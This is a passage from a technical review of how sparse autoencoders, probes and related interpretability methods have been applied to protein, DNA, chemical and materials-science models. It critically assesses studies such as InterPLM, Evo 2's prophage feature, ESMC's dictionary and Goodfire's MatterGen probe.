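The 2,548 features are 25% of all features and the 46 neurons are 14% of all neurons, a smaller gap than in the raw counts because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The number of concepts and the shuffled control are better evidence. If a large dictionary were enough to produce matches, the SAEs trained on the shuffled network would have matched some concepts too. They matched only single types of amino acid, with hundreds of features, because even a shuffled network carries information about which amino acid it received.

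Simon and Zou did use labels to choose the SAEs. Of the 20 for each layer, they selected the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on part of the first half of the proteins. They did not use the second half for this choice, so the scores on it are fair, but those scores describe SAEs picked for their agreement with the database.

Simon and Zou regard the gap between neurons and features as strong evidence of superposition. The gap is consistent with superposition, but a simpler explanation is that the concepts don't overlap and their directions just don't line up with single neurons. If so, individual neurons would match the concepts badly, but an SAE could still find them. A space with 320 dimensions has room for all 143 concepts without overlap.

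Many of the 2,548 features are close variants of one another. Three features in one cluster all matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins that bring nutrients through the outer membrane of some bacteria. One responded to almost nothing else and had an F1 score of 0.998. The other two also responded to barrels in unrelated proteins, which lowered their precision and reduced their F1 scores to 0.793 and 0.611. In a cluster for kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, each feature activated most strongly at a slightly different place in the binding site.

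Swiss-Prot annotations accounted for less than 20% of the features across all layers. Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe the rest. They gave it a feature's activations on some proteins, along with those proteins' database records, and asked for a description of the feature. They then asked it to predict from that description how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72. But Claude also had the database records for the test proteins, so it could recognise a protein family by name. The result shows that the descriptions are informative to a reader with those records, but not that anyone could apply them to an unstudied protein.

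Some mismatches between features and Swiss-Prot turned out to be missing annotations in Swiss-Prot. Feature 939 responds to one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in InterPro, a separate database. Another feature picked out an unlabelled domain of a type found in many protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro listed that domain for the protein. In both cases, InterPro confirmed that the protein contains the motif or domain, but not that it lies where the feature activated.

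A third feature activates beside where certain sugar-attaching enzymes hold their sugar donor and a magnesium ion. Only one of the proteins had labels for those binding sites, and Simon and Zou used the feature to suggest where the sites lie in the others. They could not check these locations against any database and said that further work was needed. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often an apparent false positive is really a missing label.

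Later protein researchers could copy SAE methods from InterPLM instead of from language-model papers. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied InterPLM's SAE architecture to a model trained to predict how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Features associated with heat-resistant nanobodies responded to disulfide bonds and other known stabilisers, and also to some amino acids that nobody had linked to stability.

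### Protein families and whole-protein properties

Recognising a protein's family should help a network guess a hidden amino acid, because related proteins tend to have the same amino acid at the same position. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found many features that fit this strategy. Their project, InterProt, applied TopK SAEs, also borrowed from AI alignment research, to the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. One feature responded strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that protect bacteria from penicillin, and only weakly to similar helices in other proteins.

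A feature counted as family-specific if its activation could separate one family from the other proteins in Swiss-Prot with an F1 above 0.7. Such features were most common in the early-to-middle layers, but their number also depended on the SAE's settings. Allowing fewer active features per amino acid, or using a larger dictionary, produced more of them from the same layer. The share of family-specific features alone is therefore weak evidence about ESM-2, and a comparison between layers under the same settings is more informative.

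Adams and colleagues then used the features to explain predictions about whole proteins. They averaged each feature's strength over a protein and trained linear probes on the averages. These probes performed about as well as probes trained on ESM-2's ordinary activations. Their advantage is that each weight belongs to a feature a biologist can look up.

One probe predicted where in the cell a protein ends up. One of the features with the largest weights for the nucleus detected a signal that the cell uses to send proteins there, which consists of two clusters of the amino acids lysine and arginine, 10 to 12 amino acids apart. The feature responded to both clusters and tolerated gaps of different lengths. For proteins that leave the cell, the top feature marked the spot where the cell cuts off the tag that directs them outward. Biologists already knew about these signals, but Adams and colleagues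 argue that the method would have pointed to them even if nobody had known about them.

The probe for melting temperature, which used data on 48,000 proteins from 13 species, revealed a weakness in ESM-2. In layer 24, the features with the largest weights each detected just one amino acid: arginine, tyrosine or leucine for a high melting temperature, and glutamine, aspartic acid or threonine for a low one. The probe was therefore mostly counting amino acids, which would explain an earlier finding that larger protein models are no better at this task, since a small model can count them too.

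Other features with large weights are harder to explain. One that helped predict whether a protein sits in a membrane responds mostly to runs of the amino acid alanine, whose role there is unclear. Adams and colleagues suggest that this feature could reflect unknown biology, a bias in the data, or a flaw in the SAE or ESM-2, but the probe does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Their probes had to average over positions because ESM-2 describes a protein one amino acid at a time. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025), Gujral, Bafna and colleagues trained some SAEs directly on a single list of numbers for the whole protein, and others on the lists for individual amino acids. *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* (MIT News) gives the example of an expansion from 480 numbers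 to about 20,000 features.

Whole-protein features suit the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do, because most of its terms describe a protein as a whole. The catalogue is a hierarchy, with broad terms such as "catalytic activity" at the top and narrow ones such as "NAD+ kinase activity" further down. Gujral and colleagues found features in ESM-2's activations that were closely associated with terms at every level. Claude, which they also used for labelling, linked features to particular enzyme families and to proteins involved in smell and taste.

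They also tried transcoders. A transcoder, in its usual form, reads what goes into the MLP of a layer and tries to predict what comes out. With $a$ for the input and $M$ for the MLP, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert M(a) - \hat{y}(a)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{y}(a)$ is a sum of dictionary directions, with some constraint to keep the features sparse. If a transcoder feature activates on zinc-binding sites, its dictionary direction is what it adds to the predicted output there, so it approximates a step of the computation. An SAE feature only describes what is present at one point. Both types proved more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons in all the versions that the team trained. Transcoders were another copy from language-model research.

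Simon and Zou's preprint used SAEs on protein language models in November 2024, nine months before the study, which MIT News called the first to do so. An outside scientist quoted in The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* more accurately described the study as among the first in a group of similar papers.

### From sequence features to predicted structures

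None of these studies showed how the features contribute to predicting a protein's structure. ESMFold predicts structure by feeding the activations of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 into a second network. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained SAEs on two layers of that ESM-2, including its last, layer 36.

They wanted features at several scales, since proteins have short motifs inside larger domains, and they adopted the Matryoshka SAE. An ordinary SAE has to rebuild the activation with its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to do so with only the first part of the dictionary, then with a larger part, and so on. If $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ features, the main loss is

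$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2$$

In one version, the SAE's dictionary had 10,240 features in four groups of roughly 20, 160, 1,280 and 8,780. The first 20 features had to give a tolerable reconstruction on their own, which pushed them towards broad properties and left the details to later groups. This design was chosen for a biological reason, but it was copied from two posts on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2024.

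Parsan and colleagues found that the nested groups made no difference in the main test of interpretability. Matryoshka and TopK SAEs each matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts under Simon and Zou's grading method. The size of the protein model mattered much more. On the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, with a dictionary of the same size, the Matryoshka SAE matched 72 concepts and the TopK SAE matched 95. Simon and Zou had reported up to 143 for the same model, but they used a different list of concepts and selected SAEs for good matches, so counts from different studies are a poor guide to which method is better.

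ESMFold normally uses every layer of ESM-2, so a bad reconstruction of one layer could go unnoticed. To prevent this, Parsan and colleagues removed all layers except the last. They then compared ESMFold's predictions with experimental structures, measuring the typical distance between matching atoms in angstroms (Å).

| What ESMFold received from ESM-2 | Average distance from experiment |
|---|---|
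| All layers | 3.1 Å |
| Layer 36 only | 2.9 Å |
| The SAE's reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 Å |
| Nothing | 15.1 Å |

On average, the reconstruction keeps nearly everything that ESMFold needs, but the effect varied between proteins. The distance between ESMFold's predictions with the reconstruction and with the real layer 36 averaged 3.1 Å, with a standard deviation of 4.4 Å. Because a distance can't be negative, a spread that wide means that the SAE changed a few structures a great deal. The test used only 17 of the 34 proteins in its benchmark, because Parsan and colleagues left out the longest ones and those that ESMFold already got badly wrong. In a separate comparison across dictionary settings, between 8 and 32 active features per amino acid were enough for reasonable structures.

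They then steered ESMFold with one of the Matryoshka SAE's first 20 features, which tracked hydrophobicity, the tendency of an amino acid to avoid water. Hydrophobic amino acids usually sit in the core of a protein. When the team reduced this feature while ESMFold folded myoglobin, the oxygen-storing protein in muscle, the predicted structure opened up and the surface that water could reach grew by 31.5%. This happened even though ESMFold still had the correct amino acid sequence as a separate input. Reducing four randomly chosen features had little or no effect.

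Pushing the hydrophobicity feature up made ESM-2's predicted amino acids more hydrophobic, as expected. The protein's exposed surface hardly changed at first, but grew by 16% at the strongest setting. A more hydrophobic protein shouldn't expose more surface, so strong steering in either direction seems to disturb the structure somewhat.

The steered structure is wrong as a prediction about myoglobin, since neither the protein nor its sequence has changed. The experiment shows that ESMFold takes some of its information about which amino acids belong in the core from ESM-2's activations, and that this information can override the sequence. Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller model or an ordinary probe might have produced the same effect.

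### The ESMC dictionary

The largest of these protein dictionaries is for ESMC, a successor to ESM-2 whose biggest version has 6 billion parameters. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* describes the release, which came with a 2026 preprint, *Language modeling materializes a world model of protein biology*. The main SAE takes its input from layer 60, about three quarters of the way through the network, and expands the 2,560 activation values for each amino acid into 16,384 features. It uses plain TopK, keeping the 64 strongest features for each amino acid and setting the other 99.6% to zero.

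Biohub also released SAEs for every layer of three sizes of ESMC. For one layer of each model, it released a further set with 16 to 512 active features and dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features. A small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a large one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biologists can choose the level of detail that suits their question.

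To make distinctive features stand out, Biohub borrowed a formula from text search, where it reduces the importance of words that occur in every document. If $a$ is a feature's activation, $a_{\max}$ its highest activation in a large protein database, $N$ the number of proteins there and $f$ the number that activate it, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{a}{a_{\max}} \log\frac{N}{f}$$

With natural logarithms, a feature at full strength scores about 4.6 if 1% of proteins activate it and 0.1 if 90% do. This adjustment comes after training and does not change the SAE.

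Biohub also published its features in a new way. Earlier teams built websites for browsing features. Biohub used the SAE to describe 6.8 billion proteins in its ESM Atlas, so people can look up a protein's features without running the model. AI agents labeled every feature. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, which uses the features to predict what enzymes do, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the agents ran on GPT-5. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features), binding sites for other molecules (2,984) and domains (2,254).

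A language model will usually describe a feature when asked to, so a feature can have a label without having a clear meaning. In InterPLM, where a match had to pass a test against curated annotations, fewer than one feature in five had a label. Biohub describes its features as approximately monosemantic, meaning that each captures a single concept. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined 24 entries in a dictionary for layer 60 of a protein model by plotting the amino acids that activated each one most strongly. Most of the plots had a dense centre with several arms. For one entry, 30.1% of the annotated amino acids in one arm belonged to the DUF1214 domain, compared with 0.7% in the other arms. A single label for an entry like that would leave out much of what activates it.

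### Evo 2

Evo 2's design is further from a language model's. Most of its layers use convolutions, which combine information from a window of positions, and only a few use attention. But it keeps one list of numbers for each DNA letter in a sequence, so an ordinary SAE could be trained on it. The Evo 2 team and Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version, expanding the 4,096 numbers for each letter to 32,768 features. Half the training data came from organisms with a cell nucleus and half from organisms without one. BatchTopK has some appeal for DNA because it lets the SAE use few features for a repetitive stretch and more for the start of a gene.

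The preprint appeared in 2025 and the paper in Nature in 2026. In the bacterium E. coli, the team found features for protein-coding stretches, the gaps between genes, and the genes for two kinds of functional RNA. In human DNA, they found features that matched the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene kept in the final RNA message, and introns, the parts the cell cuts out. Some features tracked helices and sheets in the proteins that the DNA encodes, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA.

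The team checked these features mostly by comparing where they activated with existing genome annotations or, for the helices and sheets, with a predicted protein structure. These comparisons can't establish that Evo 2 uses the information to predict DNA. Researchers would need interventions like those in patching studies of protein models to show that.

The best-known feature, number 19746, responds to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. That makes sense if the feature detects viral origin and not just the usual layout of a prophage.

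*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tested the feature on all the genomes in its test set. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places. The team grouped the activations into regions and scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2. That is impressive for a feature learned without labels, but the feature is less reliable than the clean examples alone would suggest.

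There is much less evidence for steering. The 2025 preprint didn't show that strengthening a feature makes Evo 2 generate the corresponding kind of DNA. The team did get Evo 2 to generate DNA with a chosen pattern of open and tightly packed regions, but they did it by producing many candidate stretches and keeping those that two other networks, Enformer and Borzoi, scored well.

### Adapting the SAE to sequences

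*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* also used layer 26 of Evo 2, noting Goodfire's earlier use of it, but trained new SAEs to help tell real insertions and deletions in human genomes from errors in the data. The final SAE was trained only on the DNA around 40,437 such changes, and its loss combined TopK with an L1 penalty and two further terms. The paper tested 31 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. This is a modest adaptation, and most of it would work equally well on text.

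*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) makes a change more specific to biology. Functional motifs in proteins are usually runs of neighbouring amino acids, but an ordinary SAE treats every position separately. It might activate a feature at the first, third and fifth amino acids of a motif and miss the ones between. MotifAE adds a smoothness term to the loss that encourages each feature to activate consistently across neighbouring positions. Hou and colleagues report that it identified known motifs markedly better than a standard SAE. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025), another adaptation, guides the features towards biological concepts during training.

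However, a smoothness term works against features that should activate at isolated positions. One example is a feature for an enzyme's active site, because the amino acids that carry out the reaction are often far apart in the sequence and come together only when the protein folds.

### Rebuilding the SAE for pairs

Boltz-2's lists for pairs of positions called for a new design. In PairSAE, the summary that Migliorini and colleagues made of these lists relies on singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table of numbers. Each position $i$ appears in the pair data both as a row (its pairs with every $j$) and as a column (the pairs that every $j$ has with it). The method gives each position $r$ numbers for its role as a row and $r$ for its role as a column. The encoder reads these $2r$ numbers together with Boltz-2's ordinary activation for that position and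 produces the feature strengths $h_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the list for each pair from the features of its two members:

$$\hat{z}_{i,j} = D_{\text{row}}\,h_i + D_{\text{col}}\,h_j + b$$

This keeps the number of features manageable, but the sum limits what the decoder can represent. Suppose one of the numbers for each pair is 1 when the two positions touch and 0 when they don't. Position 1 touches 3 and position 2 touches 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 2 doesn't touch 3. The decoder's values for (1, 3) and (2, 4) must have the same total as its values for (1, 4) and (2, 3), because both totals add the row parts of 1 and 2 to the column parts of 3 and 4. The true totals are 2 and 0, so the closest the decoder can get is 0.5 for all four pairs. PairSAE can represent how each position tends to interact, but it can't fully reconstruct which positions interact with each other, which is the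 main information that pair lists can hold and ordinary activations can't.

Even so, many features matched annotations well. One for the active site of proteases, enzymes that cut proteins, had an F1 of 0.93 and activated on a protease from HIV. Another, for disulfide bonds, scored 0.79 by individual unit. At the middle layer, 29.1% of concepts had a good feature by individual unit, compared with 0.8% for the neurons of ESM-2. But ESM-2 is a different network, and its neurons are a weak baseline, as InterPLM had already shown. A comparison with an ordinary SAE on Boltz-2's activations would have shown whether the new design improved on it.

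Migliorini and colleagues also asked which features are associated with Boltz-2's predictions of binding affinity, which is how tightly a protein holds a small molecule. They fitted a linear model to predict this affinity from each feature's highest value in a complex, with an L1 penalty that gave all but 291 of the 16,384 features a weight of zero. The model explained about 53% of the variation in predicted affinity. Most of the ten most influential features at each of the two layers they studied activated on the small molecule and not on the protein. Databases have few annotations for the parts of such molecules, so the team couldn't say what those features represent.

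## Uptake in chemistry and materials science

Database annotations for small molecules are scarce, but chemists can answer many questions without a database. For example, a program can check a molecule's structure for a particular group of atoms in a fraction of a second.

### Substructures as labels

Chemists describe groups of atoms in SMARTS, a pattern language that extends SMILES. Paracetamol, for example, is `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` in SMILES. Lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring, parentheses enclose side branches, and the two 1s mark where the ring closes. The SMARTS pattern `C(=O)N` describes an amide, a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen and single-bonded to a nitrogen. RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, turns the SMILES string into a graph of 11 non-hydrogen atoms, finds the pattern once and returns the three atoms that match.

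Those three atoms are the labels for testing a feature. Suppose a feature activates on the amide's carbon and oxygen, and on the other oxygen, which is attached to the ring. Two of the three atoms it activates on are in the amide, so its precision is 0.67. The amide has three atoms in total, so recall is also 0.67, as is F1. Researchers repeat this over thousands of molecules.

Paracetamol can also be written `c1cc(O)ccc1NC(C)=O`. A text search for `C(=O)N` would miss the amide in this string, but RDKit finds the same three atoms because it compares bonds. Researchers can therefore test whether a feature depends on the chemistry or the spelling by rewriting the molecule and checking whether the feature still activates on the same atoms.

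In protein work, an apparent false positive may be a missing label in Swiss-Prot. With a SMARTS pattern, no label can be missing because a program can determine exactly whether a feature matches, but researchers still have to choose which patterns to test. The amide pattern `C(=O)N`, for example, also matches ureas, which have a nitrogen on both sides of the carbon and which chemists usually classify separately. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, point out that chemistry has no "gold-standard" list of concepts like those for proteins and DNA.

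### Four studies of chemical language models

The first studies to use SAEs on chemical language models came out in December 2025, a year after InterPLM. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) studied IBM's SMI-TED, which compresses a whole molecule into one list of 768 numbers and can turn that list back into SMILES. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025), published the same month, analyzed a small generator that the team had trained itself. For *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) trained a family of 42 generators called NovoMolGen and used SAEs to follow what the networks learned. Kenneth and colleagues studied MolFormer, which fills in hidden characters much as ESM-2 fills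 in amino acids.

| Study | Network | SAE | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | SMI-TED | TopK, $k$ = 80 | 6,144 |
| Varadi and colleagues | 6 layers, 25 million parameters | L1 | 2,048 to 8,192 per layer |
| Balaji and colleagues | NovoMolGen, 32-million-parameter version | BatchTopK | 8,192 |
| Kenneth and colleagues | MolFormer, 12 layers | TopK, $k$ = 128 | 3,072 per layer |

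All four teams copied their SAEs from earlier work. Two people who developed InterProt, the ESM-2 project, went on to work on the MolFormer study.

### Features compared with neurons

Cohen and colleagues tested 14 functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule much of its chemical behaviour. For each group, they compared the single feature and the single neuron with the highest F1. The features did better, especially on rare groups. Nitrate occurs in only 5,167 of the 5 million training molecules, about 0.1%. The best feature detected it with an F1 of 1.000, and the best neuron with an F1 of 0.056. For cyanamide, which is about as rare, the scores were 0.667 and 0.030.

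This comparison favours the SAE. There are eight times as many features as neurons, so the best feature had more chances to score well. The network can also spread information about nitrate over dozens of neurons instead of encoding it in one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they need stronger baselines.

Balaji and colleagues ran a fairer test, using RDKit to label 10,000 molecules for ten common functional groups. They averaged a middle layer's activations over each molecule, then trained two linear probes for each group, one on all 512 neurons and the other on all 8,192 SAE features. The SAE probes did better for seven of the ten groups, a gain Balaji and colleagues call "modest". The largest difference was 0.034 (for aniline, 0.986 compared with 0.952). For the other three groups, the neuron probes did better by at most 0.003.

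These results are compatible because the neurons hold nearly all the information about common groups, and the SAE gathers it into single features that a chemist can inspect. This makes the network much easier to interpret but improves prediction only slightly. Part of that small improvement may come from the averaging. A feature that is active only on an amide keeps its signal when averaged over a long molecule, whereas a neuron's response to the amide gets mixed with its responses to the rest of the molecule. Balaji's team did not test rare groups such as nitrate, where the SAE's advantage might have been larger.

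Varadi and colleagues scored how well a feature picks out a group within a single molecule. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ be its average activation on the characters that belong to the group, $\mu_{\text{out}}$ its average on the others, $\sigma$ its standard deviation over the whole string and $p$ the share of characters in the group. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

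$$\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is the ordinary correlation between the activation and the yes-or-no label. Paracetamol's string has 18 characters, and 3 of them are amide atoms. If the feature from the earlier example has strength 1 on its three hits and 0 elsewhere, its average is 2/3 on the amide atoms and 1/15 on the other characters. Here $\sigma$ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so they cancel and the score is the difference between the averages, 0.6.

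By the study's measure of specificity, the best SAE feature for a functional group beat both the best neuron and the best principal component. One feature activates on fluorine attached to an aromatic ring and responds only weakly to fluorine elsewhere. Another activates on the second nitrogen of a urea. The two nitrogens in a simple urea are chemically alike, and the "second" is the one that comes later in the string representing the molecule. A network that processes the string from left to right can't identify a urea until it reaches that nitrogen, so this feature reflects reading order as well as chemistry.

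### Chemistry and spelling

Varadi's team also rewrote molecules' strings to start from a different atom, and compared the features that activated. In the earliest layer, the overlap was about 0.97, where 1 means the same set of features. In deeper layers, the overlap fell and the strengths of the features changed more. Larger dictionaries were more sensitive to the rewriting.

MolFormer's features were more easily disturbed. Kenneth and colleagues made about 100,000 pairs of a standard string and a rewritten one, and about 300,000 pairs of a valid string and one deliberately broken by an error such as an unclosed ring or an atom with too many bonds. Rewriting a string changed the features more than breaking it did, even though the rewritten string describes the same molecule. The researchers attribute this to features that track position. One feature in layer 6, for example, is strongest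 on the first closing brackets in a string and weakens towards the end.

The comparison is somewhat unequal, because rewriting a string can move every character, while most of the errors changed only a few. MolFormer was also trained on just one standard spelling of each molecule, so its training did not push it to treat other spellings as equivalent. Still, a chemist who used its features to compare molecules would have to standardise the strings first.

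Kenneth and colleagues matched features against a library of nearly 5,000 SMARTS patterns and counted those with an F1 of at least 0.5. Many features in the middle layers matched an atom in a particular setting. MolFormer seems to have features for the bonded pairs C=O, C–N and C–O, rather than one feature for amides and another for carboxylic acids, `C(=O)O`. An amide activates the C=O and C–N features, and an acid activates the C=O and C–O features. A search for a single amide feature would therefore give MolFormer a poor score, even though a probe that combined two features could find amides easily.

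### Changing the molecule

To test whether the features affect the network's output, Cohen and colleagues set one to zero and had SMI-TED turn the altered list of numbers back into a molecule. Removing a feature for carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen) produced a molecule with the same core but a five-carbon chain in place of the carbonyl. In other examples, an amine became a methyl group, and a fluorine became a methyl, a hydroxyl or another halogen. These selected examples show that a feature can control a substructure, but Cohen and colleagues don't report how often such edits work.

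Varadi's study gives firmer numbers for a network that generates molecules in SMILES, where every ring needs a matching pair of digits. Removing one attention head, L1H2, left only 25.4% of the generated molecules valid, compared with 79.6% after removing another head, L2H7, and 90.3% after removing a random head. When the network closes a ring, however, L1H2 gives just 3.3% of its attention to the digit that opened it, while L2H7 gives 30.7%, so attention alone would have pointed to the wrong head as the one responsible for matching. L1H2 is also in an earlier layer than L2H7, so it can't be using L2H7's output from the same step.

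The network also represents how many more bonds each atom can form. A carbon atom forms four bonds in all, so one that already has three can form only one more. A linear probe on layer 3 predicted the remaining number with 99.08% accuracy. Strengthening the probe's direction in the activations made double and triple bonds more likely and single bonds less likely. The network's top prediction rarely changed, though, which suggests that the direction influences the prediction but doesn't determine it.

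### Predicting what molecules do

Substructures are easy to check, but drug developers care more about what a molecule does in the body. Cohen and colleagues trained models to predict toxicity to mitochondria, one set on SMI-TED's neurons and another on its SAE features. The average area under the precision-recall curve was almost identical, at 0.603 for neurons and 0.606 for features. But only 19 features were significant predictors, compared with 213 neurons, which makes them more manageable to inspect.

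They also found a feature that activates on just three molecules in their dataset, all active at the same three opioid receptors. Two are close relatives, but the third has a rather different structure, and 247 other molecules contain everything the three have in common but don't activate the feature. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SMI-TED has learned something related to what the molecules do. But three molecules are very few, and among 6,144 features, some will group molecules with a shared target by chance.

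Kenneth and colleagues tried 21 prediction tasks on how the body absorbs, processes and is harmed by drugs. Linear models based on SAE features did best on 16, MolFormer's own activations on 4 and a set of standard chemical descriptors on 1. For predicting whether a molecule causes mutations, the three most important features detected nitrogen bonded to nitrogen, nitro groups and azides, all of which toxicologists already associate with mutagenicity.

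A network whose internal representations reveal more about chemistry is not necessarily better at designing molecules. Balaji and colleagues measured how well linear probes could predict physical and chemical properties such as molecular weight. The share of variation that the probes explained, $R^2$, rose from 0.74 in a network with 0.5 million parameters to 0.94 in one with a billion. But the total score on a benchmark of 22 molecule-design tasks rose only from 16.45 at 5 million parameters to 16.68 at a billion. The team's explanation is that evolution has shaped protein and DNA sequences for function, whereas chemical libraries mostly reflect what chemists can make. A network trained on such a library learns to write valid molecules, but the data contain little information about what those molecules are good for.

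### A probe inside MatterGen

The best-known application to materials uses a probe to intervene while the network is running. MatterGen generates crystals by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Researchers can fine-tune it to target a property such as the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current. A setting called γ controls how strongly this target steers the generation. Raising γ puts more materials in the target range but makes them more alike.

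MatterGen has no way to notice partway through that a crystal is going wrong. Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, a 2026 project with the materials company Radical AI, adds a check at every step:

1. MatterGen proposes a slightly less noisy version of the crystal.
2. A probe reads MatterGen's activations and predicts the band gap of the finished material.
3. If the prediction is better than before, the search accepts the proposal.
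4. If it is worse, the search accepts the proposal only some of the time, and less often the worse it is.

Suppose the target is 5 electronvolts (eV) and the probe predicts 3 for the current crystal. The search accepts a proposal with a prediction of 3.5. It has a fair chance of accepting one with a prediction of 2.8, and a poor chance of accepting one with a prediction of 1. Accepting some bad steps keeps the search from getting stuck, since the path to a better crystal may pass through worse ones.

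Goodfire tested this on band gaps from 4 to 6 eV. Without the probe, 15% of the generated materials fell within the range, but only 6.5%, or 65 per 1,000, were also stable, unique (unlike the others in the batch) and novel (not already known). Goodfire puts the gain from the probe at about 27% in one place and about 30% in another, which makes 83 to 85 successes per 1,000, around 20 more than without it. A chart caption in the same article gives the baseline as roughly 10%, in which case the total would rise from 100 to about 130.

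The improvement held at every value of γ that Goodfire tried, from 1 to 3, so strengthening MatterGen's guidance toward the target would not have matched it. But generating about 1,300 materials instead of 1,000 would also yield 30% more candidates, so the probe saves work only if the search adds less than about 30% to the computing time for each material. Goodfire reports no comparison of running times. It also doesn't compare the probe with a predictor that uses the half-finished crystal itself as input, which would show whether the activations add anything.

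Goodfire also determined "success" by calculation, approximating the band gaps instead of measuring them. It describes density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing a material's energy, as the usual standard for stability, but says researchers often replace it with a faster machine-learning model. Goodfire doesn't say in the article which it used to count a candidate as stable. "Novel" typically means absent from MatterGen's training data, so a known material missing from that data would count as novel. Radical AI runs robotic laboratories, but Goodfire reports no attempt in the article to make any of the candidates.

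Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability* had stated the broader aim of extracting "the underlying physical and chemical principles" that such models have learned. The probe is useful but does not achieve this aim, since it gives a value for a crystal's band gap without explaining why the crystal has it.

### Interatomic potentials and general language models

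Many materials scientists rely on a different type of network, the machine-learned interatomic potential. It takes the positions of atoms and predicts their energy and the forces on them, which lets researchers simulate how a material behaves. They usually train it on DFT results, and it runs much faster than DFT.

Researchers have begun probing these networks. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) describes probes on two potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, for the band gap, which was not a training target. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.890 and 0.907 on about 31,000 test materials. Nearly half of these were metals, whose band gap is zero, so a probe could earn much of its score by telling metals from non-metals. On the non-metals alone, the scores were still 0.859 and 0.881. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training, $R^2$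 dropped to about −0.01, which rules out the possibility that the probes were flexible enough to fit any labels.

MACE, another widely used potential, represents a material's composition more clearly than its structure. *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* (2026) reports that, in attempts to reconstruct materials from MACE's activations, composition was easier to recover than the crystal's symmetry or the shape of its repeating unit cell. The activations also carried structural information about materials made entirely of carbon, so they encode more than composition. *MatBind* (2026) used linear probes to test whether a network that combines several kinds of data about a material represents metallic character and crystal system.

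General language models learn materials science from text, and the usual interpretability tools work on them without adjustment. Buehler (July 2026) examined a version of Google's Gemma 4 in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*. Some concepts could be read from a single internal state. Other information appeared only in how the state changed when Buehler altered the input in a controlled way, including the orientation of constitutive laws, which relate a material's response to what is done to it, as stiffness relates stretching to force. Changing selected internal representations also changed the model's answers to engineering questions. *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?* describes a three-dimensional spiral in language models' activations that matches the layout of the periodic table. Both studies concern knowledge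 that people had already written down, whereas an interatomic potential learns from calculations on atoms.

### Why there is so little work on materials

Biology has far more of this research than chemistry or materials science. Migliorini and colleagues cite five SAE studies of ESM-2 alone, and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* covers three more networks. Chemistry has the four studies above and the earlier one on a network that builds molecules piece by piece. Crystal research has the MatterGen probe and a little probing of interatomic potentials. No SAE or patching study of these potentials appears to have been published by December 2026. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), a review, calls interpretability "still notably underrepresented" in crystal generation.

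One likely reason is that many potentials have physics built into their design. In MACE, some of the internal numbers are components of vectors, which turn when the material turns. Suppose an SAE feature activates when the first component of a vector is large. Rotating the crystal by 90 degrees may change (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), which switches the feature off although the material is the same. Researchers could restrict an SAE to the numbers that don't change under rotation, but they would lose the directional information. They could instead design an SAE that accounts for rotation.

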